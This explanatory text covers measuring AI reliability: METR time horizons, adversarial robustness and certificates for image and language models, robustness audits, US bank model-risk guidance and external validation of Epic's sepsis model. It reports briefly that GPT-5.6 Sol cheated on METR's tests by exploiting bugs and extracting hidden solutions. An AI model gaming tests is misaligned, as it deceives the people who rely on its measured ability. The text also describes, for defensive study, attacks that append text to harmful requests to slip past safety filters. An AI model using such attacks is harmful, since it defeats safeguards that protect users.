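Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon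 is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance.

The latest model for which METR has published both figures is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50 per cent horizon is about 17.4 hours and its 80 per cent horizon about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The model can therefore seem capable of two days' work or only a morning's, depending on which figure is used. The shorter figure is more relevant to a manager who wants to delegate work without checking it, though the model would still be expected to fail one in five tasks of that length.

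METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. If the success curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and remains so at very high success rates, the two published figures for Mythos Preview imply a 99 per cent horizon of roughly three and a half minutes. Nobody has measured this, but it illustrates how quickly the length of a suitable task shrinks as the required reliability rises.

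The published figures are uncertain too. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 8.5 to 55.1 hours for the longer horizon and 1.6 to 6.7 hours for the shorter one. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks the model cannot do, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee explained in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

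The choice of tasks also affects the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first measured an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The figure is now about 49 minutes, after METR changed its tasks and corrected its calculations.

The definition of success can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exploited bugs in METR's tests and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. Pan and colleagues' rule that a reliability claim must define failure is useful here, because the definition changes the result more than twentyfold.

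METR also found that real agents fall between the steady and erratic ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

All these tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, which is less true of most paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long in real work inside Google, and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

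Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, so a newcomer may need three hours for work similar to what an expert does in a quarter of an hour. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a company should not read a three-hour horizon as three hours of its own experts' work.

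### Hostile inputs

These tests use changes like those that happen by accident, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks. An attacker searches for any change that causes a failure, even one that would almost never happen by chance. Testing for attacks therefore requires a different measure, worst-case error, which is the share of inputs for which *at least one* allowed change makes the system wrong.

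In symbols, suppose there are *n* inputs, where each input *x* has a correct answer *y*. Let *f* be the system and *S*(*x*) the set of allowed versions of *x*. Then:

worst-case error = (1/*n*) × sum over inputs of [1 if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* for some *x*′ in *S*(*x*), otherwise 0]

Suppose a system labels 950 of 1,000 photographs of road signs correctly, but a faint change to the picture could make it mislabel 300 of those 950. Its ordinary error is 5 per cent. Its worst-case error, which also counts those 300, is 35 per cent. A test that adds random noise might miss nearly all of the 300, because the harmful changes could be a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

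A robustness measurement depends on which changes to the input are allowed. A measurement that allows only faint pixel changes doesn't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign. If repainting the sign is allowed, the correct label may change, and the system would then be right to give a different one.

Checking every allowed change to an input is usually impossible, so engineers often attack their own system and count how many inputs they can make it get wrong. This gives a minimum for the worst-case error. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence, because someone with more skill or time might succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models by describing how published defences were defeated with attacks adapted to each one. A company's report that its model resisted a fixed list of known attacks does not show that the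 model would resist an attacker who had studied its defences.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter the system's answer. Randomized smoothing is a well-known way to certify image classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a precise guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

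The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of its typical size) and the winning label has a probability *p* of more than one half, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius:

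radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

A share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its middle. For *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, so with noise of 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the original image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. If 99 per cent of the cloud lies on the correct side of the boundary between two labels, the boundary most favourable to the attacker is a straight one, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker has to move the centre to that boundary, a distance of 1.16, before half the copies fall on the wrong side and the vote is tied.

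This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 allows only small changes. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so turning one pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which the certificate does not cover. An attacker who changed every value in a 224-by-224-pixel image equally could alter each by only about 0.003 within the radius, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The certificate also does not cover a sticker, a rotated photograph, fog on the lens or a different hospital's scanner.

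The certificate also applies only to the voting system, not the original classifier. A wrong answer can have a certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Engineers must estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so they use a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. Adding more noise increases the radius if *p* stays the same, but makes the images harder to label, which tends to reduce *p* and accuracy. Classifying thousands of copies for each answer also takes time and money.

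Certificates are most informative when combined with attacks. Suppose the system for reading road signs already uses smoothing, and 600 of the 1,000 photographs have both a correct answer and a certificate covering every allowed change. Its worst-case error is then at most 40 per cent, subject to the stated confidence. If attacks have shown that the error is at least 35 per cent, the company knows that the true figure is between 35 and 40 per cent.

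### Do certificates extend to language models?

Certificates of robustness to faint noise carry over only partly to text. Text has no equivalent of faint noise, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have therefore developed certificates that hold as long as an attacker changes no more than a set number of words or tokens.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It defends against attackers who add text to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. In its simplest form, the method removes tokens from the end of the request one at a time, up to a set limit, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version. If the added text is at the end and within the limit, one version will be the original harmful request,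 so the method blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

This guarantee covers a filter's yes-or-no decision, but not attacks that completely rewrite the request or the truth of the model's answers. Other methods apply random changes and voting to text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey and colleagues, 2023) does this to defend chatbots against attacks, but its guarantee relies on an assumption about how easily small random changes disrupt an attack.

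A general-purpose agent is much harder to certify. It may read web pages, call tools and write long answers, and there is no agreed list of the changes an attacker could make or of what would count as a wrong result. As of 2026, no generally accepted certificate covers the whole behaviour of such an agent. Anyone assessing an agent that a company calls "certified robust" should therefore ask which decision the certificate covers and which changes by an attacker it allows for.

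### Auditing a robustness claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness auditing from testing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. A test produces observations about a system under particular conditions, while an audit judges whether the evidence is enough to support a claim. A robustness claim, like a reliability claim, has to state its conditions and the standard for passing. For example, a company might claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when photographs contain a stated amount of noise. Passing a test of that claim would not show that the classifier stays accurate in blur or fog. A claim about attacks also needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do.

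To find out what an audit should cover, the team reviewed 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, drew up 43 requirements and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". In response to comments, the team added a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the company's control. This matters to a company that builds its product on another firm's model, because the supplier may update the model and make earlier test results obsolete. The ratings show that practitioners find the list relevant, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow it catch more failures.

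Access also limits what an auditor can establish. An outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs can repeat tasks, reword requests and attempt attacks. An auditor who can also inspect the model's internal workings can look for weaknesses more directly. To check how the company built and tested the system, an auditor also needs the company's data, code, documentation and internal test results, Owotogbe and colleagues note. Without them, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the developers trained the system on the same tasks they later used to test it.

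## How do banks check a model before and after they use it?

Large American banks employ people who can see the data and code behind a model, which an outside auditor may never see. They do so because since 2011 their supervisors have expected someone other than a model's developers to check it. This expectation came from SR 11-7, guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with joint guidance, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

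SR 26-2 covers complex statistical, economic and financial models, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and give losses, misstated accounts and poor decisions as examples. The definition mostly concerns the bank's own finances. A model that rejects applicants who would have repaid costs the bank some profit, but those applicants must rely mainly on fair-lending law for protection.

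### One credit model, from purpose to repair

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets wants a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within 12 months. Under SR 26-2, development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The bank's statement might say that the model will help approve and price unsecured loans of up to $25,000. If the bank later wants to use the model for small businesses, it should analyse the new use first.

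The bank then decides how material the model is, based on how much business depends on its output (exposure) and what kind of decision the output serves (purpose). A model used for $3 billion of lending is clearly material. A model that schedules reminder letters may not be, and the bank might only list it and monitor its performance. The bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs.

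Next, the developers test the model on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it (an out-of-sample test) and on loans from a later period (an out-of-time test). The out-of-time test is usually harder, because the economy and the applicants may have changed.

Validators then check the developers' work for errors and limits. SR 26-2 leaves the approval procedure to the bank. Here, a committee approves the model for the stated purpose and sets the default rate at which staff must investigate.

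Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then give more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and consider extra controls. For example, it might use the new model only for loans under $5,000 until the validators finish.

### Effective challenge

The agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by experts who assess a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary, at every stage from development to monitoring. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes.

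Someone with no training in statistics may not notice that the developers tested the model on the same borrowers they used to build it. A lending manager whose bonus grows with the number of loans may notice but keep quiet, and a junior analyst may report the problem in a memo that nobody acts on. The professionals who told McCormack and colleagues about bonuses tied to certification were describing a lack of independence, which more technical training would not fix.

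### What validators look at

Validation has three parts in SR 26-2. One is conceptual soundness, which concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. If a bank built its model for predicting loan defaults on data from years of low unemployment, a validator can object that the data include no recession before the bank uses the model to make loans. When a model is too complex to judge from theory, the agencies suggest using interpretability measures or comparing it with other models.

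Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Back-testing, which compares past predictions with actual results, is one form of it. For this model, results are available at least a year after the prediction, because a loan has 12 months in which to default.

Through ongoing monitoring, banks look for changes in products, customers or markets that could make the model less accurate. They can use signs that appear before defaults, such as a shift in applicants' ages or incomes, or a rise in missed first payments.

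Banks can check a model's predictions only for the applicants they lent to, because they never learn whether those they rejected would have repaid. A model can therefore pass every back-test while turning away thousands of good customers.

### A back-test on 10,000 loans

The model predicted that 2.0 per cent of 10,000 loans would default, which is 200 loans. In fact 260 defaulted, or 2.6 per cent. To judge whether bad luck could explain the gap, a validator first calculates the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the default rate:

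standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

The gap of 0.6 points is about 4.3 standard errors. If defaults were independent, a correct model would produce an excess this large less than once in 10,000 back-tests.

But defaults often aren't independent. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many borrowers get into trouble together. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the defaults of any two loans, the standard error becomes:

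standard error = 0.14 × √(1 + 9,999 × *ρ*) percentage points

If the correlation between borrowers' defaults is only 0.001, the standard error rises to 0.46 points and the gap shrinks to 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. A correlation that small would be undetectable in any one pair of borrowers, but 10,000 loans make nearly 50 million pairs. The 10,000 loans therefore estimate the default rate only about as precisely as 900 independent loans would.

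The validator therefore cannot tell from the overall gap whether the model is wrong or the year was bad. If the model was meant to forecast that year's defaults rather than a long-run average, failing to predict a bad year is still an error. Either way, if the loans are of equal size and the bank loses 60 per cent of each one that defaults, it loses 1.56 per cent of its lending instead of the 1.2 per cent it expected. A margin of 1.4 per cent would have covered the expected losses but not the actual ones.

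Dividing up the loans can help to find the cause.

| How the borrower applied | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a branch | 8,000 | 120 (1.5%) | 124 (1.55%) |
| Through a price-comparison website | 2,000 | 80 (4.0%) | 136 (6.8%) |

Nearly all the excess comes from the website, which the bank joined after building the model. A recession would probably have hurt branch customers too, so distribution shift is the likelier explanation, although website borrowers may be more vulnerable to a downturn.

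The bank can also use the table to choose a repair. Raising every estimate by 30 per cent would make the total right, but the bank would then overcharge branch customers and still underestimate the risk of website loans. It would do better to raise only the estimates for website applicants, by 70 per cent, as a temporary adjustment, which bankers call an overlay. Once it has enough website loans, it can rebuild the model and the validators can check the new version.

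### Models that banks buy

Banks often buy models from vendors, who may keep the code, data and method secret. The agencies still advise banks to validate these models, using their own staff or an outside firm, and to keep comparing the models' results with real outcomes. The back-test above would work on a bought model, since it needs only the predictions and the bank's loan records. Conceptual soundness is much harder to judge from outside. If the vendor will not describe the development data, the bank cannot tell whether the data included people like its customers.

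In September 2026 the agencies also proposed replacing their broader guidance on suppliers. Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* describes the proposal as a further move away from prescriptive, process-oriented supervision. The proposal was still open for comment in mid-November.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7 but is shorter and looser. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, compares the two point by point.

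| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Included methods based on mathematical theories | Must be complex; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software |
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
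| Validation | Detailed passages on checking code, early warnings and staff overrides | The same three parts, treated briefly |
| Validators' independence | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |

SR 26-2 also contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more cautious, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. This is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, which says the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner could not criticise the invented bank merely for departing from the guidance on back-testing, but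 could step in if its faulty estimates led to unsafe lending.

The change had begun earlier for smaller banks. In October 2025 the OCC said it would stop giving negative feedback to community banks (by its definition, those with less than $30 billion in assets) solely for how often or how widely they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying SR 26-2, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

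### Proportionate or too weak?

The argument for lighter guidance is that supervisors and banks have limited time and should spend it where a mistake would do the most damage. Orrick reports complaints that SR 11-7 had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank with one stable scorecard bought from a vendor may learn little from a full validation every year.

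In October 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a broader version of this argument about bank supervision in general. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she pointed out that supervisors had 54 formal concerns about Silicon Valley Bank between 2019 and its failure in 2023, none of which addressed the interest-rate and liquidity risks at its core. Her example shows that a long list of findings can miss the main danger, but the remedy could be better findings rather than fewer validation duties.

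Critics can reply that the looser wording gives most discretion to the banks, which gain from using it. A bank judges which models are material, whether a business need is urgent, and whether its own review was rigorous. Rigour is harder for an examiner to verify than who reports to whom. The loss of detail on overrides also matters, because a bank can find out whether human judgement improved its decisions or made them worse by tracking what happened to loans that staff approved against the model's advice. A vendor's model that is immaterial at each of 500 small banks could still cause widespread losses if it fails at all of them in the same month. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider risks that their own models share, but no single bank can see the risks shared across the industry.

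Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to scrap recent limits on examiners' power to criticise banks. She warned that the limits could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

Matching the effort to the stakes is sensible, and the higher threshold already relieves most small banks. But the burden on small banks does not justify weaker language on independence for banks above $30 billion, which can afford separate validators. It is not yet known whether validation has worsened, because loans approved under lighter checks take a year or more to show their default rates, and a strong economy can hide a bad model for even longer.

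### Generative AI and agents

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". This left banks with detailed principles for familiar statistical models but almost none for the systems they understood least. A bank that uses these systems must still manage the risk. According to a footnote, its existing risk-management and governance practices should guide the controls it chooses. Stanley (2026) makes the same point to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

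Examiners asked about those systems anyway. By June 2026 they were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to say whether they had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) The framework creates no new requirements for banks. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that answer similar prompts differently, change often or depend on another company's model.

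The OCC grades uses of AI more by their consequences than by how sophisticated the model is. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A simple rule-following agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. SR 26-2, by contrast, does not count fixed-rule software as a model.

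The framework also warns against human approval that amounts to clicking a button. Reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does. The OCC is therefore asking for something close to effective challenge of individual decisions as well as of the model.

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a formal request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would gather views without imposing rules. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by mid-November. The FDIC has published a request about its technology examinations, which also covers AI threats, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* makes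 clear that the two are separate.

### The British approach

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took a firmer line on independence in *Model risk management principles for banks*, issued in 2023 and in effect since May 2024. Independent validation is one of the five principles, and the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The principles are addressed to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out most small lenders. They are supervisory expectations rather than law (unlike the EU AI Act, which sets legal requirements for many credit-scoring systems), but the PRA did not rule out criticizing banks that ignore them.

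The PRA's definition of a model is also broader. It includes mathematical methods and qualitative outputs, and makes no exception for generative AI. If a British bank covered by the principles used a generative system to write credit assessments, it would have to consider whether the system was a model that needed independent validation, while an American bank could conclude from the footnote that it was not.

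## Why can a medical AI system pass its tests and fail in another hospital?

The invented bank's model failed when a price-comparison website brought in borrowers unlike those in its data. A hospital can have the same problem, called distribution shift, on the first day it uses software developed elsewhere. A cancer centre treats sicker patients than a small community hospital. Some emergency departments get blood results within an hour and others take longer. Hospitals also differ in the images their scanners produce and in what their nurses record, and their doctors may not even agree on which patients have the disease.

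Developers usually begin with an out-of-sample test like the bank's, on patients from the hospitals that supplied their data. This internal validation cannot show that the model will work elsewhere. For external validation, researchers test the finished model on patients from other hospitals. They often do this silently, meaning the model scores patients but staff do not see the scores.

Neither test shows whether patients benefit. An accurate warning doesn't help the patient if the doctor has already noticed the illness or if nobody acts on the warning. Researchers measure the effect on patients by randomly assigning them to care with or without the system and comparing their outcomes. Without random assignment, a hospital that buys new software and hires more nurses in the same year cannot tell which change helped.

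### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

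In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured discrimination by how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

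The team also examined what would happen if staff received an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The paper gives the totals for sepsis, alerts and missed cases, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

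Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, in this case 843 of 2,552, or 33 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag, 29,775 of 35,903, or 83 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 843 of 6,971, or 12 per cent. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18 per cent of the sepsis cases, so the model was better than chance, but by less than a factor of two.

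Even the correct alerts were often unnecessary. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts the model sent. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

### Epic's reply

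Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that each health system had to find its own balance. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

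A hospital with enough staff might think those 183 patients worth 6,971 alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have caught fewer patients, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold could not have improved the discrimination of 0.63 either, because that figure is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from their different definitions of success. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well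 by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Distribution shift therefore explains only part of the failure, because Epic's own test would have overstated the model's usefulness even in the hospitals where Epic developed it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. When the researchers counted only scores from before treatment, discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

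Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine American hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

### When the disease is rarer

An alert can become less trustworthy in a new hospital even if the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a system has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

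| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the illness | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 4 |

The false alerts barely change, because most patients are free of the disease in both hospitals, but there are far fewer ill patients to find. In general:

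positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. An ill patient is eight times as likely to trigger this alert as a patient without the illness (80 per cent against 10 per cent), so an alert multiplies the odds of illness by eight. At the first hospital, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a 47 per cent probability of illness. At the other, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a 14 per cent probability. The second hospital would need a specificity of about 98 per cent for its alerts to be as trustworthy as the first hospital's.

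A nurse who moved from the first hospital to the second would find the same software right only one time in seven, instead of about half the time. She would not expect this drop from a brochure that gives only sensitivity and specificity.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released the model in 2022. The model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients, which addresses distribution shift.

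Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each done so. The new version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites fairly, the team found the score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

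| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

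If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Michigan's alerts were also less likely to be correct than MetroHealth's, because specificity was 83 per cent at Michigan and 96 per cent at MetroHealth. This outweighed the effect of sepsis being more than twice as common at Michigan, which on its own would have made alerts there more reliable. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the hospital as well as the software, so a hospital cannot simply read them off a data sheet. The Michigan and Oregon patients came from large referral centres, where many people without sepsis are ill enough to resemble those who have it. The model probably also works better on infections that patients bring with them than on those they develop in hospital.

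The bottom row shows a limit that the discrimination scores do not reflect. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases would have given warning of only about 42 per cent of the total. No software could have given much notice of sepsis that developed within an hour of arrival, but a hospital still has to count those patients when deciding how many nurses it needs to watch for sepsis.

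Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under the definition used in US hospital quality reports. Discrimination was higher under the quality-report definition (0.94 against 0.89), but a smaller share of alerts was correct (about 7 per cent against 11) because sepsis was rarer under that definition.

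The new version seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored scores that came after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, discrimination fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that performance held up before clinicians recognised sepsis. But in their study, discrimination for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

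### One patient, hundreds of scores

A patient who stays for a week receives more than 600 sepsis scores, which researchers must decide how to combine. Many studies take the highest score before sepsis begins, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never develops it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an hour-by-hour evaluation of whether sepsis followed within eight hours, using 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals around Boston. Discrimination was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5 per cent to 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

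The hourly figure is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to respond to an alert without knowing how the patient's stay will end. The paper is a preprint, though, and Tufts used the general version of the model without retraining it. At Mass General Brigham, where the model was trained locally, discrimination measured per prediction was 0.84 over the same eight-hour period.

The two research groups also give hospitals conflicting evidence about how to cope with the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after each one, which cut the total substantially in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, discrimination fell to 0.53. According to them, patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the silence then suppresses the correctly timed alert. A hospital that wants fewer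 alerts should therefore test the silencing rule as well as the model.

None of these studies measured whether the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model had improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and found 44 per cent lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis. Such a comparison can mislead if the alerts prompt staff to look harder for sepsis and diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. With the alerts, it also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent, even though just as many patients die.

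### A randomised trial of breast screening

Researchers in Sweden avoided this problem in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

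The trial therefore tested the combination of software, radiologists and a rule for dividing the work. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

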